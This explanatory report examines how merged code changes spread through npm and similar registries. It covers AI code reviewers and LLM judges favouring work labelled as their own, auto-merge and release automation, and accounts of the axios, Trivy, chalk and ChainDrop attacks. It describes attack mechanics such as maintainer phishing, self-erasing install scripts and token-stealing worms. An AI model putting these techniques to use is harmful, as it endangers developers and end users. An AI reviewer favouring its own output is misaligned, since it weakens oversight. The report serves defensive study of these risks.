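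|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own faulty drafts, so a model reviewing its own work does not repeat all its errors. Some of those repairs may just come from having a second attempt. Claude did somewhat better on the same drafts. When Claude wrote the drafts, the two reviewers repaired equally few faults, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 correct solutions. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author, although Claude's ten faulty drafts are too few to be sure.

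### Whether models favour their own work

An AI reviewer might also be lenient towards code from its own model. This is hard to measure because the model's work may deserve a high score. *Beyond the Surface (2025)* compares a model's scores for its own answers with a separate, more reliable judgement of their quality, and counts only the excess as bias. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit (2026)* summarises earlier research as showing that most of a model's preference for its own answers is legitimate, since models that write better answers also judge better. The preference is harmful when the model's answer is wrong.

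A model's preference for its own work may depend on being told whose work it is judging. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges (2026)*, ten models rated sets of rules for writing stories. They showed no preference for their own sets when they were not told who had chosen them. Labelling a set as the model's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Nobody has shown that the same happens with code, but a pull request often names the product that wrote it. A team could easily remove that name before the AI reviewer sees the change.

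GitHub records show no obvious sign that AI products are lenient when they review their own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q, three products that both write and review code, left 58–65% more comments on average on their own pull requests than on those from other products. A few pull requests with very many comments caused most of the difference, and the pull requests in the two groups may have differed in size and difficulty. A reviewer that leaves more comments also does not necessarily find more bugs.

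### Different models, fixed checks and human reviewers

Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors, but the benefit appears to depend on how strong that model is. In a test with planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help? (2026)* found that one review by the model that wrote the code and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by a strong different model, and a weak different model offered no advantage over the original.

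Yang and colleagues found even less benefit from using different models. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 57.3% of the bugs in their test, averaged over the two kinds. Merging three of its reviews into one list raised this to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. Either method cost more than three times as much as a single review. In both cases one model compiled the final list, so it may have dropped findings it could not interpret. A team could avoid this by sending the change to a person whenever any reviewer objects, but this would produce more false alarms.

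Fixed checks, such as tests and the rules that Meta's system applies alongside its AI reviewer, can catch errors that two models share. If a test in tidy-dates checks that the program rejects 29 February 2100, code with the faulty leap-year rule will fail even if every model approves it. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that their work had failed a hidden test and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

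The projects' original developers wrote the hidden tests, so these were independent of the agent. Agents also write their own tests, but in the same experiments these barely reduced the chance that a fault would go unnoticed. If an agent's code treats every fourth year as a leap year, its tests may make the same mistake and expect 29 February 2100 to exist. A team that wants independent tests should therefore keep the agent from writing or changing at least some of them.

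Human reviewers also miss bugs. About half of the bugs Yang and colleagues collected had got past people, and the best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the ones people missed. People were relatively better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, and AI reviewers at finding severe bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also cites a 2024 study in which AI models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working unaided, although the models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. A person and a model working together made fewer false reports than the model alone.

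Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If they still had doubts after a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. Developers may not be stricter in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a code revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted it, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

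People and AI reviewers might work best together. Yang and colleagues calculate that the two would find 82.1% of the bugs in their study, made up of the half that people had already caught and 64.2% of the rest. This assumes that people would search just as carefully if they had an AI review. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, because the AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned.

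## How one merged change reaches many other projects

A change merged into tidy-dates doesn't reach other projects until the maintainers publish a new version. That version can then reach live websites through other packages. Some projects have automated every step, while others leave at least one step to a person.

### From a merge to a release

A project can use a program such as semantic-release to publish a new version automatically after a merge. The program chooses the version number and writes the release notes using labels that developers put in their commit messages. If the contributor labels the leap-year repair "fix", the program raises the version number from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1, and other projects can install the new version before any maintainer has looked at it.

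A dependency update can trigger a release too. *Pre-configured shareable Semantic Release configuration for conventional commits* provides rules for projects that use semantic-release with Renovate. Some dependency updates trigger a minor release under these rules, and others trigger a patch release. If tidy-dates used them with auto-merge, a new version of month-names could lead to a new version of tidy-dates without human action.

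Nobody seems to have counted the packages that release automatically after a merge. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that release regularly and found that 42% of those on npm and 37% of those on PyPI had at least one version published by a CI workflow. Maintainers start some of these workflows by hand, so the share of packages that release automatically after a merge is lower.

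A project that uses npm's staged publishing can still automate every step before the maintainer's approval, including uploading a version to the queue from a CI job, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026).

Many CI releases carry provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that produced them. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. The rule can expose an attacker who uploads a package with a stolen password, because that upload bypasses the usual workflow. It doesn't stop a harmful change that the maintainers have merged, because the usual workflow then publishes the change with the usual record. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware includes 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own registered workflows, and the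 rule flags none of these versions.

### From one package to the next

Suppose the theatre's website does not use tidy-dates directly, but gets it through a calendar widget that another team publishes. Both the widget and the website list exact versions, check for updates daily, and merge them when the tests pass. The leap-year repair might then travel like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The maintainers of tidy-dates merge the repair |
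| 09:10 | A CI job publishes tidy-dates 2.3.1 |
| 14:00 | The widget's bot finds 2.3.1 and opens a pull request |
| 14:15 | The tests pass and the update merges |
| 14:25 | A CI job publishes a new version of the widget |
| Tuesday 06:00 | The theatre's bot finds the new widget and opens a pull request |
| 06:15 | The tests pass and the update merges |
| 06:20 | The updated website goes live |

The process takes 21 hours and 20 minutes, including more than 20 hours of waiting for the two bots. If both had checked at the right moment, it would have taken less than an hour.

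The chain stops at any step that is waiting for a person to act. If the widget's team merges updates automatically but releases by hand, version 2.3.1 stays in the team's repository until somebody publishes a release. That could take weeks, and by then someone may have discovered that the version was harmful.

The chain also stops if the merge changes only the widget's lockfile, because a package's lockfile does not apply to the projects that use the package. A new release of the widget passes 2.3.1 on only if the widget's manifest requires it or the widget's own files include a copy of the code, which developers call bundling.

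No other project installs the theatre's website as a dependency, so the chain ends there. Any harm from the site falls on the theatre and its visitors.

### Version ranges skip the middle steps

Most npm updates can reach a project without this chain of merges and releases. If the widget's manifest accepts tidy-dates ^2.3.0, the theatre can receive 2.3.1 on its next fresh install, even if the widget's team does nothing.

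Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, measured how often package updates reach dependent projects automatically. They took the last update that each package published before 2021, chose up to 50 packages that depended on it directly or indirectly, and worked out which versions npm would have installed immediately afterwards. In 90.09% of 888,294 cases, npm would have installed the new version without any developer taking action. In 9.01%, the downstream developer had to act.

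The 90% is an estimate of what could happen on a fresh install without a lockfile. It is probably somewhat high for npm as a whole, because the researchers chose downstream packages that had been up to date just before the update, and those are more likely to use wide version ranges.

If a project keeps a lockfile in its repository, dependency updates that would otherwise install automatically need a merge. In an npm study by He and colleagues, 44.21% of the GitHub projects had saved npm's lockfile in the repository. Some of the others may use another package manager's lockfile.

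A required merge does not always delay an update much. In the study by Pinckney and colleagues, when a narrow version range blocked an update, developers allowed it within a day in 91.74% of cases, largely because the same people often maintain both packages.

Version ranges spare package maintainers a chain of new releases. If every package listed exact versions, each release of tidy-dates would force the widget's team to publish a new version, which would force everyone who uses the widget to do the same, and so on. Mend, which maintains Renovate, calls this a valid reason for a package not to pin its dependencies. Bots could handle much of the extra work, but that would put more pressure on teams to merge and release without reading the changes.

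### A simple model of one step

The spread through merges depends on two quantities, the delay at each step and the number of projects that adopt a harmful version before the registry removes it:

```
delay per step = wait for the bot's check + CI + merge + release

adopters = dependents
           × share that check during the exposure window
           × share that auto-merge
```

Suppose 1,000 projects use tidy-dates, each has a bot that checks for updates once a day, and a harmful version is available for three hours. If the checks are spread evenly over the day, 3/24 of the projects, or 12.5%, check during those three hours. If 8% of the resulting pull requests merge automatically, 1,000 × 0.125 × 0.08 = 10 projects adopt the harmful version.

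| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents with an update bot | 1,000 | Illustrative |
| Frequency of checks | Daily | Illustrative; 56.2% of Dependabot configurations in 2022 |
| Exposure window | 3 hours | Close to the measured median of 3.1 hours |
| Share merged automatically | 8% | Close to the measured 8.17% of Dependabot pull requests up to 2022 |

The 3.1 hours comes from Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which attackers published 41 malicious versions of existing packages. The longest known window was 2.5 days. Somebody noticed and documented these attacks, so windows for stealthier attacks could be much longer. *Pinning Is Futile* cites an older study that put the average at 209 days. If the version stayed up for even a full day, every bot would have time to check, and the model would give 80 adopters.

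The total falls to about eight if CI and merging take half an hour, because only checks in the first two and a half hours then count. It falls to about six if 56.2% of the projects check daily, 7% monthly and the rest weekly. Projects that keep Dependabot's default three-day wait would add nothing to the total, so the model applies only to projects that have switched off the wait or use a bot without one. The model also leaves out people who merge an update by hand within the three hours, who would raise the total.

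The model counts merges, but all 125 projects whose bots check in time run the new version on their CI servers before any merge. For malware that steals keys from those servers, 125 is the more relevant number.

Ranges without lockfiles expose even more projects. Suppose 1,000 projects accept the new version and each installs its dependencies from scratch at random moments, four times a day on average. Each project then averages half an install in three hours. The chance that a project installs nothing in that time is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so about 390 of the 1,000 would install the harmful version. The rate of four installs a day is also illustrative, but a project that rebuilds often could easily exceed it.

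### When the spread would sustain itself

The ten adopters matter more if some of them are packages that publish new releases in turn. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Here a case is a package that has published a release carrying the harmful code:

```
R = dependent packages × share that check in time
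    × share that auto-merge × share that then release automatically
```

If *R* is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. The expected total number of infected packages, including the original, is 1/(1 − *R*), which is two when *R* is 0.5. If *R* is above one, the number grows until somebody intervenes or no packages are left to infect.

The number of dependents varies widely between packages, but the average is small. The map of npm that He and colleagues built has 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 links, each from a package to one of its direct dependencies. That is about five links per package, so packages have on average about five direct dependencies and five direct dependents. The table compares a package with five dependents to one with 1,000. Apart from the 8%, the shares are illustrative.

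| Exposure window | Auto-merge | Release automatically | *R* with 5 dependents | *R* with 1,000 dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8% | 10% | 0.005 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 8% | 50% | 0.025 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 8% | 50% | 0.2 | 40 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 250 |

For a package with five dependents, *R* exceeds one only if more than a fifth of them check, merge and release within the window. A harmful version of a package with 1,000 dependents could infect many others in the first generation. But the next generation would probably be much smaller, since most of the newly infected packages would have few dependents. The most heavily used packages tend to have few or no dependencies, as He and colleagues note, so an update to another package is unlikely to reach them.

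The table also gives every new release its own exposure window. That is reasonable if the widget has bundled the harmful code, because someone has to find and remove the widget's release separately. If the widget only lists tidy-dates 2.3.1 as a dependency, the registry can stop the whole chain by removing that one version. For the harmful code to spread, all the checks along the chain then have to happen within the same three hours. The probability of this is 0.125²/2, or 0.8%, for two daily checks in a row and 0.125³/6, or 0.03%, for three, even if CI and releases took no time.

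With these inputs, a long chain of automatic merges and releases looks unlikely. A harmful version of one popular package could do far more damage in a single step, by reaching projects whose version ranges already accept it. The model also assumes that harmful code depends on somebody merging it to spread. A worm that steals maintainers' access keys can publish infected versions itself, so merge and release rules do not limit its *R*.

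### How the dependency network concentrates risk

The damage a merged change can do depends on how many other projects use the code, directly or indirectly. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped all 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. For each package, they counted the others it depended on, directly or indirectly, and the people who had permission to publish those packages. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

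They also counted how many other packages each npm package reached. The average was about 230, but each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086, or up to a quarter of npm. Twenty maintainers' accounts would have been enough to reach more than half of all packages. The event-stream package, which was used in a bitcoin-stealing attack, reached 5,466 others, and 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

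Later studies found larger numbers, though they chose their packages differently. Pinckney and colleagues found that packages that had published at least one update had an average of 168 direct and indirect dependencies. The package with the most dependents (624,883) was supports-color, which checks whether a terminal can display colours. But half of all packages had two or fewer dependents, counting indirect ones, and 90% had 30 or fewer.

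Known vulnerabilities are similarly concentrated. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) examined 1,077,946 npm packages and found that 21.6% depended on code with a known vulnerability. Half of the cases came from 23 vulnerabilities. These flaws were accidental, and many were years old, but a harmful new version of one of the packages containing them could spread through the same dependencies.

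In September 2026, Santos-Grueiro turned on pnpm's evidence rule and tried to install the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. The rule blocked 16 of them, including 14 that needed the exact release semver 6.3.1, most without listing it themselves. That release was a genuine security fix, but a maintainer had published it by hand, without the usual signed record.

npm is not the only registry with this structure. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The average project on Maven, the Java registry, had 5.4 direct and 74.9 transitive dependencies, while the average npm project had 30.9 and 52.8. The totals were almost equal, at about 80 and 84. The comparison is rough, because Arafat counted development tools for npm but apparently not for Maven. Ogenrwot et al. (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in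 the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, mapped 20.9 million links among 1.3 million Java packages and also found a few libraries at the centre.

However, updates can spread at different speeds through similar networks. Java projects usually list exact versions, according to He and colleagues, so a new release normally needs a merge at each step. A harmful version of a central Java library would therefore spread more like the ten adopters in the model than like the 390 installations.

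### Why pinning your own dependencies is not enough

Because version ranges can let in harmful versions, a team might pin every dependency it lists. The simulation in *Pinning Is Futile* showed that this helps small projects but can harm large ones.

The researchers counted the open links in each dependency tree, those that would still accept new versions automatically. In their statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of that number by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. That is 28% fewer open links in a tree of 10 packages, 17% fewer in a tree of 50, and 6% more in a tree of 1,000.

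Pinning often does little good because most of the dependency tree is outside the project's control. It can also do harm because of how npm handles version conflicts.

Suppose the theatre and tidy-dates both use month-names directly. The theatre accepts ^1.2.0 and tidy-dates accepts ^1.3.0, so npm can install one recent copy for both. If the theatre pins month-names to 1.2.0, which is too old for tidy-dates, npm has to install a second copy. The old copy may also need packages that newer versions no longer use, and it may accept a range of versions of those packages. Pinning one package therefore gives attackers more packages to target.

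He and his colleagues instead recommend that applications such as the theatre's website save a lockfile. But if a bot updates the lockfile and auto-merge accepts the change, the theatre again relies on its tests.

A package can't protect its users with its own lockfile, so the researchers also simulated a joint defence. They measured an attack's impact as the share of all npm downloads that went to packages whose version ranges would accept the harmful version. An attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages affected 1.93% of downloads on average. At npm's 2024 rate of 12 billion downloads a day, that would be about 230 million daily downloads.

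They then supposed that a small group of packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. The table shows how much this reduced the average impact. The last column shows the reduction if npm let those packages pass their entire lockfiles on to their users.

| Packages taking part | Pinning direct dependencies | Passing on a full lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

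The simulation assumes the reviewers check every update immediately and recognise every attack, so real reductions would be smaller. Passing on lockfiles would work far better than ordinary pinning, but npm now ignores lockfiles inside packages.

He and his colleagues also acknowledge that their argument depends on harmful versions going unnoticed for a significant time. If the registry removes a version within three hours, many projects that would have accepted it never install it. The 1.93% is therefore better read as the share of downloads at risk than as a forecast of the damage.

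### Staged rollout and rollback

After the update merges, the theatre still has to put it on the live website. With automatic deployment, every merge into the main branch starts a job that builds the site and replaces the live version. If the theatre deploys by hand every Thursday, an update that merges on Friday waits nearly a week, and somebody might discover a problem in that time.

A team with automatic deployment can still limit the damage with a staged rollout. It sends the new version to a small share of its servers, watches for errors, and gradually extends it to the rest. Suppose the theatre has 10,000 visitors an hour, spread evenly across 20 servers. If it tries the new version on one server for an hour, a fault that crashes the booking form affects about 500 people instead of 10,000. Monitoring software can detect the errors and stop the rollout without waiting for a person.

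A staged rollout works best for faults that show up quickly. If the new version of tidy-dates misreads some dates, the form produces no errors and the rollout continues. Theft is even harder to contain, because if all 20 servers hold the same key to the customer database, malware can steal it from any one of them.

To roll the website back to its previous version, the theatre's team restores the old lockfile and deploys again, which may take minutes. But the bad bookings remain in the database, and somebody has to replace any stolen keys. The team also has to configure its update bot to ignore the faulty version, 2.3.1. Otherwise the bot may propose it again at its next check, and auto-merge may accept it.

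The maintainers of tidy-dates cannot change what other people have installed, but they can publish 2.3.2 with the harmful change removed. Projects that accept version ranges and have no lockfile then get the repair on their next fresh install, just as they got the harmful version. Lockfiles kept 2.3.1 out of most projects, but the few projects with lockfiles that adopted it will keep it until another merge updates the lockfile.

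Quickly fixing a faulty version 2.3.1 by releasing 2.3.2 helps even projects that take no action, because a bot that checks after 2.3.2 appears will normally skip 2.3.1. Maintainers can be fast enough for this to matter, since Pinckney and colleagues found that a quarter of npm updates came within 40 minutes of the previous version.

### Removing a version from the registry

Removing a package version stops new installations everywhere at once, whatever merge rules the downstream projects have. Tanaka and colleagues report that npm maintainers can withdraw a version themselves within 72 hours of publishing it.

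But the registry cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The harmful version stays on the theatre's servers, in any company's private store of downloaded packages, and inside any package that has bundled it. If a project's lockfile specifies the removed version, the next fresh install fails. This keeps the harmful code out and alerts the team, but they cannot rebuild the project until someone changes the lockfile.

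Removing a harmless package can cause the same kind of failure on a much larger scale. Zimmermann and colleagues recount that when left-pad, a small utility, was removed in March 2016, a large share of npm packages became impossible to install because they depended on it directly or indirectly. If many packages require a harmful version, the registry may have to either leave it available or break all of them until their maintainers publish a fix.

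## What happened when harmful versions were published

In 2025 and 2026, attackers published harmful versions of several popular packages. The best evidence on auto-merge comes from the attack on axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, because a security company counted the public projects that added the harmful version and checked whether people or bots had merged it.

### The axios attack of 31 March 2026

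The attack began about two weeks earlier, according to the axios maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. Someone posing as a company founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting, where a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm account.

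The attacker then published axios 1.14.1 with one new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios's code never used. A script in that package ran during installation and downloaded a remote-control program for macOS, Windows or Linux. Axios could still send web requests, so an ordinary test of those requests would have passed. According to the security company Huntress, the script then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean one, so a developer who opened the folder later would have seen what looked like a normal package.

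| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes a harmless version of plain-crypto-js to give it a history |
| 23:59 | The attacker publishes the harmful version of plain-crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:05 | An automatic scanner run by the company Socket flags it as malware |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:23 | The first infection that Huntress observed, 89 seconds later |
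| About 00:25 | Dependabot makes the first public commit that adopts axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:27 | CI servers of the JHipster project run the harmful code |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4 for users of the older line, and outsiders notice the attack |
| About 01:00 | Dependabot proposes axios 1.14.1 to JHipster's main repository |
| About 01:16 | Auto-merge accepts it |
| 01:38 | An axios collaborator proposes a warning on the harmful versions and contacts npm |
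| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

Version 1.14.1 of axios was available for just under three hours. Users tried to warn others on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports.

JHipster, which generates starter code for web applications, had a workflow that turned on auto-merge for any Dependabot update that was not major. The attacker had numbered the harmful version as a patch, and the update merged 16 minutes after Dependabot proposed it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* gives the times for the first commit and for JHipster's merge.

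But JHipster's CI had already run the harmful code by then. Dubois (2026), a JHipster developer, forwarded a GitHub notice to the project's mailing list. The notice lists five JHipster repositories whose CI installed the harmful version and exchanged data with the attacker's server. In the main repository this started at 00:27, about half an hour before Dependabot proposed the update. The notice does not explain how the version got in, but the most likely route is a fresh installation from a version range. JHipster's developers had to replace several keys, which turning off auto-merge would not have prevented. One of the keys was for publishing to Docker Hub, where the logs showed no sign of misuse.

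### How much of the axios spread was automatic

GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that had upgraded to a harmful version of axios. Of the 527 still available when it did its analysis, 313 had received the change through a direct push to a branch and 214 through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests (111 by Dependabot, 30 by Renovate and 13 by others). Of these 154, 95 were merged, 50 of them by a bot.

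| How the harmful version came in | Repositories | Share of the 527 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed directly to a branch | 313 | 59.4% |
| Pull request not opened by a bot | 60 | 11.4% |
| Pull request opened by a bot, not merged | 59 | 11.2% |
| Pull request opened by a bot, merged by a person | 45 | 8.5% |
| Pull request opened and merged by bots | 50 | 9.5% |

Fully automatic merges therefore made up about 9.5% of the analysed cases. People merged almost as many of the bots' pull requests themselves, although they had less than three hours to do it. GitGuardian doesn't say how closely they reviewed the changes.

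The true share could be higher, because GitGuardian does not say how many of the 313 direct pushes came from programs. Renovate's merges without a pull request, for example, would look like direct pushes. But some of the pushes may have gone to side branches that were never merged into the main branch.

The 368 unavailable repositories make the share even more uncertain. It would be 5.6% (50 of 895) if none of them had merged the update automatically, and 47% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but 9.5% is not a precise estimate for all public repositories.

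Auto-merge was more common among updates that bots proposed. Bots merged 32% of these, compared with the 8.17% that He and colleagues found for Dependabot up to 2022. At 32% instead of 8%, the earlier model of a three-hour attack would give about 40 adopters instead of ten. Auto-merge may have become more common since 2022. The 32% figure may also be too high if projects that never merged the update were more likely to delete the evidence, for instance by closing the pull request and removing its branch.

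The bots' pull requests also exposed CI servers. If CI installed the new version in all 154 cases, about three times as many projects ran the harmful code in CI as merged it automatically.

### Installations that left no commit

GitGuardian could count only changes recorded in public repositories. Companies keep most of their code in private ones, and many installations change no file in any repository.

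Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers, saw at least 135 of those computers contact the attacker's server. It attributes the speed of the first infection to automated systems and developers' computers that accepted a range of axios versions without a lockfile. Some computers received axios indirectly, including one where the harmful package was inside a set of tools for WordPress developers.

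OpenAI was also affected when one of its GitHub workflows downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The company used this workflow to sign its macOS applications so that users could verify they were genuine. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident to the workflow's configuration, which referred to an action by a movable tag and set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their applications. It found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or altered its software. The company does not mention an update bot or a merge.

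Straßberger (2026) suspected on the day of the attack that other projects had run the code in CI because they updated dependencies automatically, possibly including Authelia, a program that manages logins. Nobody has published a total for such installations. The 9.5% measures only how the harmful version entered public repositories, and auto-merge's share of all infections was probably smaller.

GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked passwords and keys, and its article recommends such tools, so it has a reason to stress how fast automation spreads an attack. Its counts are still useful, and they don't entirely support its emphasis on bots, since direct pushes were six times as common as fully automatic merges.

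### The Trivy action and the moving pins

Trivy is a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and many projects run it in CI through a ready-made GitHub action. Attackers compromised this action in March 2026, shortly before the axios attack. According to GitGuardian, they were able to because Aqua had not dealt with all the credentials leaked in an earlier attack.

Update bots then proposed the harmful version of the action to other projects. Because the update changed the CI workflow itself, the tests meant to check it often ran the attacker's code as one of their steps.

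In a few cases, Renovate replaced a pinned commit with the attacker's commit while the version label stayed the same, so the pin gave no protection. GitGuardian recommends a Renovate setting that updates a pin only when the version label also changes, and says this would have prevented some of the compromises. The setting would not help against an attacker who publishes under a new label.

The damage depended on which trigger started a project's workflow. GitHub's ordinary pull_request trigger withheld the project's secrets and let the code read the repository but not change it. The attacker could still copy the source code of a private project. A similar trigger, pull_request_target, gave the code every secret stored in the CI settings.

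GitGuardian does not say how many projects were exposed by bots in this way. The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers stole developers' access tokens through Trivy, then infected more than 47 npm packages with a worm called CanisterWorm. Some of those tokens may have come from projects where a bot had updated the action, but no source has traced their origin.

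### Chalk and debug

In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. These packages have more than two billion combined downloads a week, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The harmful versions were available for about two hours.

The code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in web pages so that payments would go to the attacker. To do this, it had to reach a live website and run in a visitor's browser, so installing it on a CI server did little damage. What happens after installation matters much more for this kind of attack than it did with axios. If the theatre's website had used chalk in its pages, the code would have reached visitors only if the theatre had installed the new version, built the site and put it online within the two hours, or soon afterwards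 from a copy it had already downloaded.

An update bot that ran once a day had about a one-in-twelve chance of checking for updates during those two hours. GitHub's article warns that two hours is more than enough for a bot to propose a new version, but gives no figure for how many did. The two billion weekly downloads measure the packages' normal popularity. Spread evenly, they would come to about 24 million every two hours, but many of those would be for older versions fixed in lockfiles.

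### The ChainDrop worm

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a package that programs use to store and look up data. At 09:02 UTC the attacker pushed a harmful commit directly to the main branch, and at 09:35 the project's own release workflow published it as keyv 6.0.0. The resulting worm had infected 444 packages and 2,212 versions by 13:20, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity.

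The attacker made the harmful code look like a deliberate feature by including a test in the commit that required the new installation script to be present. The attacker deleted the test 21 minutes later, just before the release. The package's working code was identical to that of the previous test release, and everything harmful was in the script and the two files it used.

When a developer or a CI server installed an infected package, the script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, the worm spread by looking for an npm token that allowed publishing without a second identity check. If it found one, it listed every package the victim could publish, downloaded the latest version of each, added the harmful files, raised the patch number and uploaded the result.

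The victims' merge rules could not stop this, and Microsoft found that many of the harmful versions had no corresponding commit, pull request or tag.

Likhith's figures separate the two ways in which the harmful versions reached npm:

| Route to npm | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used the maintainer's account and the projects' own release workflows | 11 | 11 |
| The worm published with credentials stolen from other victims | 433 | 2,201 |

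Stolen credentials account for 422 of the 433 packages (97.5%), although the other 11 include the most popular ones. Relatively few break-ins were behind the total, and 335 of the packages (77%) share one of four name prefixes, such as @servicetitan. An attacker with one stolen token that has wide publishing rights can infect dozens of packages within minutes.

Auto-merge could still have helped the worm reach some victims, because each victim first had to install an infected package. Keyv 6.0.0 was a major version, and most merge rules require a person to approve those. The other ten packages in the first group were patch versions, so updates to them could have merged automatically. No source reports how often that happened.

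At least one project appears to have installed a harmful version without merging an update. StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public CI runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the attacker's server. Excluding its own experiments, it found ten, all in Backstage, a program for building websites that companies' developers use to manage their software. Backstage's tests create a new application and install the latest versions of its dependencies, so the project's lockfile did not apply. The affected runs included both Renovate's pull requests and ordinary changes to the main branch. These jobs had no stored secrets, and StepSecurity found no evidence that Backstage had lost any credentials.

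The ten runs are a small share of 44,000, but the search covered only projects that use StepSecurity's monitoring tool. It also looked for only one server address, but Elastic saw the worm use a second one.

### Why the ChainDrop counts differ

Published counts of the infected packages range from about 400 to more than 1,000:

| Source | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 400 | – |
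| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| Integrity360, a security company | 452 | More than 2,251 |
| Aikido, another security company, as cited in CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* | At least 868 | More than 1,380 |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) | – | More than 1,300 |
| A column in SC Media | More than 1,280 | – |

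Some of the differences come from timing. The worm was still publishing when the first reports appeared, and Likhith's count stops at 13:20 on the first day. Others come from whether a source counted packages or versions. The worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so the number of versions grew much faster than the number of packages. The 1,280 packages in the SC Media column may be versions, since the figure is close to Singapore's version count.

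Timing and labels do not fully explain the differences between the counts. Aikido counted almost twice as many packages as Likhith but far fewer versions, so the two companies must have detected different parts of the attack or applied different tests. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* notes that nobody has published a complete, independently checked list. The attack involved several hundred packages or more, but the exact number is unclear.

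### Why valid provenance did not help

Provenance, the signed record of how a release was built, would have helped against the axios attack. The project normally published its main line through a CI workflow, but the attacker uploaded the harmful version by hand, so it lacked the usual record. However, the workflow gave npm both a long-lived token and a newer, short-lived identity, and npm uses the token when it has both, according to Huntress. The maintainers therefore still depended on a token that could be stolen, even though they had set up the safer method.

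Keyv 6.0.0 had a valid provenance record, which showed that the project's own workflow had built the package from a particular commit in its repository. But the attacker had written that commit. Even a strict check of the repository and workflow names would have passed, because both were genuine.

An earlier attack had the same result without a stolen maintainer account, as far as its published description shows. On 11 May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), they exploited unsafe pull_request_target workflows and tampered with files that CI stores for reuse in later runs. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the attack the first documented case of harmful npm packages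 with valid provenance.

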